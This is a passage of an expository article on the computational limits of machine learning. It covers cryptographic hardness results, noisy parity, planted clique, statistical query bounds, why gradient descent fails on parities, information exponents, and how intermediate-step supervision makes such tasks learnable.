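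Even a very weak learner would let the tester distinguish F_s from a random function. If the learner is 51% accurate on F_s, the tester expects 51,000 correct predictions on 100,000 new inputs, compared with 50,000 for a random function, and the standard deviation is only about 158. In Bogdanov and Rosen's exact version, a learner of size t with an error of ½ − ε on k-bit inputs gives the tester an advantage of at least ε − t/2ᵏ. The small subtracted term accounts for the chance that the learner has already asked about the test input. The argument also covers learners that choose their own examples.

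Goldreich and colleagues had already expressed pseudorandomness as a failure to learn. In their "query-and-learn" test, an algorithm queries a function on inputs of its choice, then picks a new input. It is given either the function's output on that input or a random string, and must say which it received. They proved that every efficient algorithm fails this test on a family of functions if and only if the family passes all efficient tests of randomness.

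Valiant's informal version of the argument assumed a cipher that stays secure even when an attacker can choose messages and see their encryptions. The connection between ciphers and learning also constrains cryptographers. They cannot build a pseudorandom function out of a single linear threshold function, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff, because efficient algorithms can learn such functions from random examples.

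### Why the form of the hypothesis makes no difference

Some hardness results apply only to learners that must state their answer in a particular form. Consider rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D)", with any number of conditions inside each bracket. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent rule:

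(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D).

Rules of this second form are easy to learn. The learner starts with every possible clause of up to two conditions and deletes each clause that a positive example violates. The original difficulty came from the required form of the answer.

The cryptographic argument has no such gap, because the tester uses only the hypothesis's predictions. The hypothesis can be a formula, a neural network or any other program, as long as it computes them in polynomial time.

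Kearns and Valiant extended the argument to much simpler classes than general circuits in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). They treated an eavesdropper on public-key encryption as a learner. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, Alice publishes the modulus 33 and the exponent 3. To send her the message 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. Alice knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so she can work out the decryption exponent, 7. She then divides 31⁷ by 33 and recovers the message as the remainder, 4.

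The encryption rule is public, so Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt any message she likes. Encrypting 2 gives 8, so she knows that 8 decrypts to 2. She can produce as many labelled examples of decryption this way as she has time for. The decryption function is also simple, since Alice's computer runs it quickly. But when the modulus has hundreds of digits, RSA is secure only if Eve cannot learn that function from her examples. With a one-time pad, there would be no compact rule for her to learn.

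Kearns and Valiant modified such functions so that they could be computed by Boolean formulae, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states that read their input one symbol at a time) and constant-depth threshold circuits, which resemble simple neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these classes, even one that predicted only slightly better than guessing, would break RSA and factor a widely used type of large number.

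### Parity with wrong labels

Noisy parity is perhaps the simplest example of such a gap. With 100 switches and perfect labels, Gaussian elimination finds the wiring in about a million steps. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, a label provides at most 0.53 bits of information about the wiring, so finding 100 unknown bits requires at least 188 examples. With around 250 examples, there is about a 99% chance that the true wiring fits the data better than any other. The noise therefore only doubles or triples the amount of data required.

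It does much more damage to elimination, which works by adding examples together. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman show how the errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels (mod 2) is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

For η = 0.1 this gives:

| Labels added together | Chance that the sum is right |
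|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 55.4% |
| 16 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 50.0007% |

Elimination on 100 switches typically adds about 50 labels to work out whether one switch is wired, so its answer is barely better than a random guess.

Their algorithm collects many more examples to use shorter sums. It divides the 100 positions into five blocks of 20 and draws about five million examples. It then groups the examples by their last block, which has about a million possible patterns, and within each group adds one example to each of the others. The last block cancels because all members of a group share it. After four rounds, one for each of the last four blocks, only the first block can contain ones, and each remaining example is a sum of 16 originals. One of them may have only switch 1 on. Its label then indicates whether switch 1 is wired, with a 51.4% chance of being right. A majority vote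 becomes reliable after about twelve thousand repetitions with new data.

That procedure uses on the order of 10¹¹ examples to avoid searching through 2¹⁰⁰ wirings for the one that best fits a few hundred examples. For 100 switches, redrawing 100 examples until all are correct is quicker, but the procedure becomes worthwhile as the number of switches, n, grows. Its time and data both grow as 2 to a power proportional to n/log n, whereas the time to check every candidate grows as 2ⁿ. Bogdanov and Rosen mention a later variant, by Vadim Lyubashevsky, that needs far fewer examples but more time. Extra data can therefore replace some computation here, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time.

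### Planted cliques and other statistical problems

Statisticians have found similar gaps in problems unrelated to secret codes. In one such problem, a fair coin toss decides whether each two people in a group of a million know each other. Somebody then secretly picks 100 of them and introduces them all to one another. The task is to find this "planted clique", a group in which everyone knows everyone else.

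The data are enough to identify the group. In a random network of this size, the largest group of mutual acquaintances almost certainly has fewer than 40 members, so a group of 100 is almost certainly not there by chance. Checking every set of 40 people would reveal it, but there are about 10¹⁹² such sets.

Faster methods look for statistical signs of the clique. An ordinary person has about 500,000 acquaintances, with a standard deviation of 500. Membership in a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 more, or one standard deviation, and methods based on the network's eigenvalues can detect that pattern. Membership in a clique of 100 adds only about 50. In general, known polynomial-time algorithms work only when the clique's size is at least proportional to the square root of the number of people. The clique is identifiable, however, once its size is a little larger than twice the base-2 logarithm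 of that number.

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the same three regimes in many problems. Where the signal is weakest, no algorithm can succeed. With a somewhat stronger signal, success is possible in principle but no known polynomial-time algorithm achieves it, and with a stronger signal still, efficient algorithms work. Examples include detecting communities in networks and sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction of high variation that involves only a few variables. They compare five ways of gathering evidence that the middle regime is really hard:

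| Framework | Evidence of hardness | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions | A fast solution would also solve planted clique or another problem that researchers believe to be hard | Suitable reductions are hard to find, and they inherit the original conjecture |
| Statistical queries | Algorithms that use only approximate averages of the data need too many of them | Other algorithms can do better |
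| Landscape analysis | A region of high cost separates typical starting points from the solution, so local search gets stuck | A different cost function may have no such barrier |
| Sum of squares | A powerful hierarchy of optimization methods fails at its cheaper levels | The proofs are difficult |
| Low-degree polynomials | No polynomial of low degree in the data detects the signal | Some efficient algorithms succeed where it predicts failure |

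The frameworks sometimes give conflicting results. To find a hidden pattern in a symmetric four-dimensional array with p entries along each side, statistical-query algorithms need about p³ samples, but methods based on eigenvalues succeed with about p². For p = 100, that is a million samples compared with ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. Landscape analysis is misleading for planted clique itself, where the usual cost function has a barrier even for cliques that other methods find easily. Failure within one framework is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than a reduction, though a reduction is only as reliable as the conjecture behind it.

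### What is proved and what is conjectured

Mathematicians have proved that the examples are sufficient, that one-way functions yield pseudorandom functions, and that an efficient learner for small circuits would break those pseudorandom functions. No one has proved that one-way functions exist.

Such a proof would settle the question of P versus NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP contains those for which such algorithms can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a key fits a set of examples, so if P equalled NP, one could also find the key, and no pseudorandom function would be secure. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and remains open.

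As far as anyone knows, a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish the cryptographic assumptions used to show that learning is infeasible. It would imply only that every efficient algorithm for certain problems fails on some inputs, while cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly all randomly chosen keys. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, note that every known hardness result for learners with a free choice of hypothesis relies on an assumption from cryptography or about typical-case difficulty. They think standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP are unlikely to replace these without a dramatic breakthrough.

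The assumptions also vary in strength. General circuits are hard to learn if any one-way function exists. The hardness results for formulae and automata assume that particular problems, such as factoring, are hard, and noisy parity and planted clique each depend on their own conjecture. In general, hardness results for simpler functions require more specific assumptions.

### What an attack on one scheme changes

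Confidence in these specific assumptions comes largely from years of failed attacks, so a successful attack can reduce it. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Bogdanov and Rosen describe two attacks that exploit patterns in the cipher's outputs instead of trying every key. Biham and Shamir's attack learns the cipher from 2⁴⁷ queries in a similar amount of time, and Matsui's needs 2⁴³ queries.

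Such attacks change estimates of how much work it takes to break a particular scheme. An attack that reduces the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴ would make the scheme insecure at its current key length, but if the number of steps still grows exponentially with key length, doubling the length restores the security margin. Likewise, the DES key is now far too short, but cryptographers still regard the cipher's design as remarkably secure despite both attacks.

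To remove the general gap, someone would need an efficient attack on every candidate one-way function, including those nobody has proposed yet. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers would undermine results that rest on RSA, but not those that rest on noisy parity.

### Whether natural data are easier

The main objection to applying these results elsewhere is that cryptographers design their functions to be unlearnable, and nobody designs photographs or sentences that way. PAC learning also requires success on every function in a class and every distribution of inputs, including the hardest. Engineers have successfully trained large neural networks even though theorists had proved, under standard assumptions, that much smaller ones are hard to learn in general.

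The objection is right that no theorem here proves any particular natural dataset hard to learn. But a pseudorandom function is hard to predict for random keys and uniformly random inputs, not just for a few unlucky ones, and it doesn't have to look like a cipher. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a candidate that Avrim Blum and colleagues proposed. With 1,000 input bits, it uses two random sets of about ten positions each. The label is the majority value in the first set, flipped if the second contains an odd number of ones. The labels have no noise and depend on at most 20 input bits. Around 11,500 examples are enough for 99% accuracy in principle, but the running time of the best known algorithms grows faster than any polynomial.

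Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, examined whether only networks with contrived weights are hard to learn. They studied two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are drawn at random from a normal, uniform or similar distribution, and proved, under one assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn most such networks on every input distribution. So no property shared by 90% of these random networks could make them easy to learn. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell long lists of random constraints, which almost always contradict themselves, from lists that have a solution. Each constraint requires at least one of K true-or-false variables to have a stated value. The theorem allows an adversary to choose the inputs after seeing the weights, so natural inputs may be easier.

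Their 2021 paper uses ordinary inputs instead. The construction starts with a secret string of n bits. Each example names a few positions in the string, and its label is a fixed function of the bits there, such as the parity of some of them combined with the majority of the others. Oded Goldreich proposed that for suitable functions this process is one-way, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find a string that produces the labels. Daniely and Vardi assume more strongly that the labels look random to every efficient algorithm, even when the list of labels is very long. As before, a learner that predicted the labels on a held-out test set would distinguish them from coin tosses.

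Because each label depends on only k secret bits, a formula with at most 2ᵏ terms can compute it, one term for each pattern that produces a 1. Small networks can do the same. Mixing the coded examples with ordinary random inputs in the right proportions gives the learner exactly a standard input distribution. This proves that, under the paper's assumption, three-layer networks are hard to learn even on inputs from the standard normal distribution. The number of hidden neurons can be any small fixed power of n, such as n^0.1. The inputs here are natural, but the weights encode the secret string, so neither theorem covers natural weights and natural inputs together.

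More recent work supports part of the objection. In *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) study labels that depend on one or a few hidden directions in normally distributed inputs. They note that, apart from parity-like functions, the hardest cases usually rely on exact cancellations, and a small change to the function often makes them easy. But they also find gaps in less contrived cases, where the function is symmetric and the labels are very noisy. For one large group of functions, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, a learner with unlimited computation needs on the order of 100 examples per input dimension, while the best algorithm in a broad class of iterative methods needs on the order of 10,000.

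More data closes that kind of gap, whereas no known algorithm learns noisy parity efficiently, however many examples it has. It is therefore reasonable to expect many natural tasks to be much easier than the worst cases, although a task whose answer depends on a parity-like combination of many features might not be. The objection is weakest when somebody chooses the function to defeat a learner, for example to hide a behaviour in a model.

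## What gradient descent fails to find

Gaussian elimination easily finds the rule for the lamp with 100 switches when the labels are correct. Ordinary neural networks trained by gradient descent make no progress on the same problem. The examples determine the rule, a fast algorithm finds it and the network can represent it, so the failure must come from how training uses the examples.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures how wrong its predictions are. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Averaging over every possible input would take too long, so engineers estimate the gradient from one example or a small batch at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

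In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on randomly chosen parities of d bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d units, enough to represent any of the parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time, even though forty examples are enough to identify a 30-bit parity with 99.9% probability.

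### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) describes learners that never see individual examples. Instead, the learner specifies a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a tolerance α, and an oracle returns some number within α of the probability that a random example has the property. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many of these statistical queries, and α must be at least 1 over some polynomial. The limit on α keeps the number of examples needed polynomial, since estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² examples.

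Kearns wanted a general way to cope with wrong labels. Random errors change averages in a predictable way that a learner can correct for. Kearns proved that any class of rules that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable when random errors affect any fixed share of labels below one half. Practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable, with the notable exception of parity, was learnable from statistical queries.

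Suppose the learner measures how often switch 7 and the lamp are in the same state. The result is one half for every wiring except the one that uses switch 7 alone, so this query tests only one candidate. More elaborate queries can test more candidates, but not many more. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Therefore, for any quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on the input, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, and it can have a sizeable correlation with only a few of them.

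The oracle can therefore answer each query as if the labels were coin tosses. That answer is within the tolerance for all but at most 1/(4α²) parities. With α = 0.001, each query rules out at most 250,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities, so eliminating the wrong ones would take around 5 × 10²⁴ queries.

Kearns made the same point in terms of variance. For a parity of n bits chosen at random, the true answer to any fixed query has variance at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². Unlike the cryptographic results, the proof needs no unproven assumption. The bound limits what the learner can find out about the data, so unlimited computation on the answers would not help.

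### How little the gradient depends on the rule

The gradient is also an average over examples. Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let h be the target rule, with labels of +1 and −1. For the squared loss, half the average of (p_w(x) − h(x))², the gradient is

∇F_h(w) = E[p_w(x) ∇p_w(x)] − E[h(x) ∇p_w(x)].

Only the second term depends on the target, and it is a list of correlations between h and fixed functions of the input, one for each weight. Because the squares of each function's correlations have a limited sum across all the parities, the average parity must have a tiny share. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if H is a set of uncorrelated targets, then

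Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

The left side is the average squared distance between the gradient for a random target in H and the mean gradient over H. G(w)² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For parities of d bits, |H| is 2ᵈ.

At any fixed setting of the weights, the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity produced the labels. With 50 bits, its variance across parities is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ times G². The sampling noise in a gradient estimated from B examples typically has a variance of order G²/B, so a single batch would need around 10¹⁵ examples before the noise was as small as the differences between parities. With 100 bits, it would need about 10³⁰.

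The bound applies to any architecture, so adding layers or units does not help unless G becomes exponentially large. The bound also shows that the difficulty comes from having to choose among many rules. A designer who knew the wiring could build a network to match it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all d bits, which is a single rule fixed in advance.

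Local minima, which people often blame for failed training, are settings of the weights that are not the best overall but where every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that no such minima obstruct learning for a tree-shaped network learning the parity of all its inputs. Further progress from a half-learned state may still be very difficult, because a downhill path can be too flat for a noisy gradient to reveal.

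### Rules that use only a few switches

If exactly four of the lamp's 30 switches are wired, there are only 27,405 candidate rules, compared with about a billion when the number of wired switches is unknown. The gradient therefore depends much more on which rule is right. In general, lower bounds for statistical queries imply that gradient descent with a constant level of noise needs at least n^Ω(k) steps when k of n switches are wired. The exponent grows in proportion to k, so the task is feasible for small k but soon becomes infeasible as k rises.

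The experiments in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) came close to this limit. They covered 10, 20 or 30 switches with two, three or four of them wired, and used 15 kinds of network, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. With k of n switches wired, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. The networks had no built-in information that only a few switches mattered.

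Most of the loss curves stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence suggests that training was not a blind search that eventually got lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million trials of one small case did. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's random starting weights, and different random examples with the same starting weights gave similar curves.

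The gradient differed between wired and unwired switches from the start. With switches and labels written as +1 and −1, the gradient for a neuron's weight on switch i depends on the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x), where σ′ is the slope of the neuron's response. The product y·xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 wired switches if switch i is wired, and a parity of k + 1 switches if it is not. A typical neuron correlates slightly better with the smaller parity, so weights on wired switches tend to get slightly larger updates. Repeated steps amplify the difference until the network has learned the whole wired set. For one idealised network, the paper proves that the error is at least 49% for nearly all the time before continuous gradient descent succeeds. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) points out that such guarantees hold even for networks whose width does not grow with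 n.

A flat loss curve is weak evidence of whether a network is learning. The loss can stay flat while a network makes progress toward a solution, but it also stays flat when a network fails to learn the parity of 50 out of 100 input bits.

### Single-index models and the information exponent

Parity is an extreme case, so theorists also study smoother rules. In a single-index model, the label depends on the input only through one weighted sum:

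y = φ(u·x).

A single-index model applies a function φ to the weighted sum u·x, where x is a list of d numbers, usually independent draws from a normal distribution, and u is an unknown direction. For example, a credit decision might depend on a thousand measurements only through a single score. Multi-index models use a few such sums. Defilippis and colleagues note that this wider family includes two-layer networks and sparse parities.

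The information exponent measures how hard it is to get a first hint of u. It is defined using the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is normally distributed. The exponent k of a rule is the degree of the first of these polynomials that correlates with φ(z). For φ(z) = tanh(z), an S-shaped curve, k is 1 because the label tends to rise with z. For φ(z) = z² − 1, k is 2. For φ(z) = z² exp(−z²), k is 4 because the correlation with z² − 1 is exactly zero.

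*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows in a short calculation why the exponent matters. A neuron with random weights starts nearly at right angles to u, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The average gradient's component along u is proportional to that cosine raised to the power k − 1, or d^(−(k−1)/2). The gradient from one example has length about √d, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions. Averaging over d^(k−1) examples is just enough to make the gradient point towards u better than a random direction would. With d = 1,000, that is a million examples for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4.

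### Ordinary training as a random walk

Calculations like this one do not prove that a real training run fails. Most earlier proofs applied to altered versions of the algorithm, such as ones that add artificial noise to the gradients, keep the weights on a sphere or use a very small learning rate. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves lower bounds for standard SGD, which updates the weights using one new example at a time.

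Their argument starts from a neuron with weight vector w. Each example xₜ changes w by −η aₜ xₜ, where η is the learning rate and aₜ is a single number that depends on the loss. After T steps,

w_T = w₀ − η (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_T x_T).

If the numbers aₜ were constants and the inputs were normally distributed, the weight vector would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. It would grow longer, but its cosine with u would stay around 1/√d.

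In real training, aₜ depends on the current example and all the earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir show that the walk still behaves roughly the same way as long as rare, very large updates don't dominate it. They measure this risk with a "gradient condition number", κ, which is the largest possible squared gradient with respect to the outputs of the network's first layer, divided by the smallest average squared gradient in any direction. If κ doesn't grow much with d, noise lengthens the weight vector in all directions far more than it moves the vector towards u.

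The main theorem then gives a lower bound on how long the weights stay nearly uncorrelated with the target direction. Let ψ be an upper bound on the true gradient while the alignment between the two is still about 1/√d. After T steps, the signal adds up to at most about Tψ and the noise to about √T, so the signal cannot exceed the noise until T reaches about 1/ψ². Until then, the alignment and the loss both stay near their starting values.

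For the periodic target sin(u·x), where u has length √d, ψ is exponentially small. The sine oscillates so often across typical inputs that it has almost no correlation with any function of a different direction. Parity is a special case, since it alternates each time one more wired switch is on. For a two-layer network with a learning rate of at most 1/d, Barzilai and Shamir proved that, with high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if the network's neurons compute sines. No polynomial number of examples is enough in this setting, although other algorithms can learn these targets efficiently.

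The guarantee is weak at moderate sizes. With d = 1,000 it covers only about 22,000 steps, while with d = 1,000,000 it covers more than 10⁴³. The theorem would also hold with any exponent below one half in place of one third, which could raise the figure for d = 1,000 to as much as about 10¹³ steps. The theorem shows how the difficulty grows with d, but it is less useful for predicting the outcome of a particular run.

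For a rule with information exponent k whose direction u has a fixed length, the same theorem implies that standard SGD needs about d^max(k−1, 1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. One example is a target that multiplies p bounded functions with zero mean, each depending on its own direction, much as a parity multiplies p switches. Its information exponent is p, so SGD needs about d^(p−1) examples to learn it. The bound extends to deep networks if the first layer is much narrower than d and κ stays bounded. Two-layer networks can be much wider, and their form ensures that κ stays bounded.

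These results assume normally distributed inputs, one example per step, and the correlation loss, which is minus the product of prediction and label. The authors expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples, which fits the random-walk argument.

### Small changes to the algorithm

The information exponent depends on how training uses the labels. For example, φ(z) = z³ − 3z has k = 3. The label y is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is correlated with it, so replacing every y by y³ lowers the exponent to 1. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials.

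Training can transform the labels without anyone intending it. Defilippis and colleagues list reusing data, changing the loss and slightly perturbing the target as ways to avoid the limit set by the information exponent. When data is reused, the first step leaves a trace of each label in the weights, and the second step multiplies that trace by the same label. The gradient then contains powers of the label that a single pass would not produce.

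Chen and colleagues designed a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that combines label transformations with deliberate perturbations of the weights. For a generative exponent s, it needs about d^(s/2) examples, or d if that is larger, which matches the statistical query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the figures for d = 1,000 are:

| φ(z) | Information exponent | Examples for one-pass SGD | Generative exponent | Examples for the modified method |
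|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| z² − 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 1,000,000,000 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Reusing data can help even where transforming the labels cannot. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, studied φ(z) = z² with large values cut off, for which both exponents are 2. One-pass SGD needs on the order of d log d examples, while gradient descent on the whole dataset at every step needs only on the order of d and recovers the direction exactly in about log d steps. Without the cut-off, gradient descent with the correlation loss loses this advantage, because a few inputs with very large labels dominate the average.

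A large information exponent is therefore evidence that one-pass training with a particular loss will struggle, but much weaker evidence that gradient methods in general will. Transforming the labels does not help with parities over many bits, because a parity label takes only two values and cubing it adds nothing new. It does not help with periodic targets either, because any transformation of sin(u·x) is still a periodic function of u·x, and the gradient still contains almost no information about u.

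### Where statistical query bounds mislead

A statistical query bound is an imperfect prediction about SGD, though researchers often treat it as one. The oracle's errors can be whatever best hides the answer, whereas the errors in SGD come from random examples and may contain information about the rule.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, used this difference to construct a counterexample. Their network has carefully chosen starting weights and, when trained by SGD on one example at a time, can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, which learns parities. The starting weights do not depend on the rule to be learned, and the method tolerates some noise in the gradients.

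They also proved that the trick stops working when each step averages over many examples. If training adds noise of size σ to gradients from batches of m examples, then

error ≥ ½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

C is the average squared correlation between two random targets, which is about 2⁻ⁿ for parities. J is the total gradient the network would accumulate if trained on random labels. With enormous batches and a tiny C, the error stays near one half. With a batch size of m = 1, the bound no longer rules out success, because the gradient from a single example can record that example in the weights, even though the average gradient contains almost no information about the rule.

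Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ of the gradients. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learning algorithm that uses examples. If b is far larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner. For ρ = 0.001 and n = 100, the first limit is 125 examples and the second is several million. The power of SGD between these limits is not fully known.

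The special network is not evidence that ordinary networks can learn parity. Barzilai and Shamir call it highly synthetic and observe that its κ becomes infinite, because the gradients of some neurons vanish once those neurons have stored their data. It is still unknown whether κ is large only for contrived networks. A stable algorithm can also do what no efficient statistical query learner can. The algorithm in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* learns parities from any distribution of inputs, and it is stable in the sense that two runs on separate datasets usually return the same rule if they share their random choices.

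The bounds can also be far too pessimistic about easy tasks. In one example from Barzilai and Shamir, the label copies one of d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. They prove that a learner may need at least ½τ²d queries to an oracle that returns an average vector with a total error of up to τ. With a million inputs and τ = 0.1, that is 5,000 queries. Yet 40 examples almost certainly identify the right input, because any given wrong input matches all 40 labels with a probability of about 10⁻¹². SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network also needs only on the order of log d examples. The bound is so high because it allows the oracle to put all its error on the one coordinate that matters, which random sampling almost never does. Barzilai and Shamir cite a similar mismatch for finding a hidden direction in noisy d × d matrices, where the statistical query bound suggests about d² samples are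 needed but gradient methods need about d.

Statistical query bounds are therefore evidence that SGD may fail, which should be checked by other means. Barzilai and Shamir's theorems now provide that check for periodic targets and, under one-pass training, for rules with a high information exponent. For parities over many bits, the bound on the average gradient is proved without relying on the comparison with statistical queries. Some networks trained by SGD can learn these parities, but experiments and proofs that add noise to the gradient suggest that ordinary networks cannot.

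Even for ordinary networks, the failure depends on how the examples are generated. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) replaces independent settings of the switches with a random walk, where each setting differs slightly from the last. For a fixed number of wired switches, a two-layer network trained on this data with a suitable loss learns a parity in a number of steps proportional to d. In experiments with 50 switches, five of them wired, a four-layer network with the ordinary squared loss also learned the rule from random-walk data, while the baselines learned nothing significant. When only one switch changes at a time, a change in the lamp shows that the switch is wired, which no pair of unrelated settings shows as directly.

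## How the form of supervision changes what can be learned

A network that learns nothing about the parity of a set of switches from independent settings can learn it when one switch changes at a time. Adding labels that show how each answer was reached can also help, without changing the inputs.

### Parity with running totals

Suppose the person who wired the lamp also writes down a running total. If the wired switches are i₁, i₂, …, i_k, in order, the first total is the position of switch i₁, and each later one is

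s_j = (s_{j−1} + x_{i_j}) mod 2.

The last total is the state of the lamp. In the earlier five-switch example, where switches 1, 3 and 4 were wired and the setting was 10110, the totals are 1, 0 and 1. Each total after the first is the XOR of only two bits, the previous total and one switch.

Two consecutive totals differ exactly when the newly added switch is on. A learner can find that switch by comparing the differences with each of the 100 switches in turn, so each step has 100 candidates, rather than the 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole wiring.

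The running totals also help when labels are noisy, a case where Gaussian elimination fails. If 500 of 1,000 switches are wired and every total, including the last, is wrong one time in ten, two or three thousand final labels would determine the wiring, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it from them. With the running totals, the difference between two neighbouring totals is correct when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time, so it matches the right switch on about 82% of examples and any other switch on about 50%. With 400 examples, a learner can identify all 500 wired switches with a probability above 99.9%, and a computer can make the comparisons in less than a second.

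### What the theorems on intermediate steps assume

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a neural network can use such labels. They arranged the partial parities as a tree. The lowest level has the parity of each pair of relevant bits, the next level combines those parities, and the top is the final answer. The training data list all these values after the input. While the network learns to predict each value, it receives the correct earlier ones as input, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time, it has to use its own earlier predictions instead.

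Errors could accumulate across the steps, but the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 49 steps that each fail one time in a thousand, that chance is at most 4.9%.

Their theorem covers a simple recurrent network in which SGD adjusts only the central weights. It guarantees a training time that is polynomial in the sequence length but exponential in the number of earlier values each step depends on. Each partial parity depends on only two earlier values. Without these intermediate steps, the final answer depends on half the input bits, so the guaranteed training time grows exponentially with the input length.

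The same argument extends to every function that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute, because a small circuit can compute any such function and each gate needs only a few earlier values. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any polynomial-time algorithm that sees only inputs and final answers. The contrast is weaker for parity, because the result that it cannot be learned from inputs and final answers alone applies to full gradient descent and not to SGD. Still, in one experiment, a transformer the size of BERT easily learned 32-bit parity with partial results, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after two million training steps.

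Training on intermediate steps can help even a linear predictor. A logistic model cannot compute the XOR of two switches, x₁ and x₂, unless it is given their product as a third input. A linear model that writes one token at a time can produce that product itself. It first checks whether x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, which gives x₁x₂, and then whether x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is at least 1, which gives the XOR. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that chains of linear steps like these can compute anything a computer can compute efficiently, and that a simple learner can acquire them from examples of the chains.

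Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity. For linear predictors and parities over n bits, on the order of log n tokens are enough. With other kinds of step, the chain can be shorter if each step is harder to learn. If each step may be a parity of up to k bits, the chain needs about n/k tokens, but the difficulty of learning a step with gradient-like methods grows exponentially with k. For 100 bits, steps of two bits require about 50 tokens, and there are roughly 5,000 possible pairs of input bits. Steps of ten bits require about ten tokens, but there are some 17 trillion possible sets of ten input bits.

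In an accompanying experiment, a network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from fully written-out calculations. It got 96.9% of unseen products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4. Because this compares a specialized model with a general one, it mainly illustrates how well a crude architecture can perform when trained on good step-by-step data.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, reached a stronger conclusion for a one-layer transformer. With teacher forcing and slightly more than d² examples, a single gradient step is enough to learn a parity on d input bits. If bits are written as +1 and −1, a partial parity multiplied by its two components is always 1, while most other products of three values average close to zero (typically about 0.003 in size with 100,000 examples). The gradient therefore identifies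 the two positions that each step should read.

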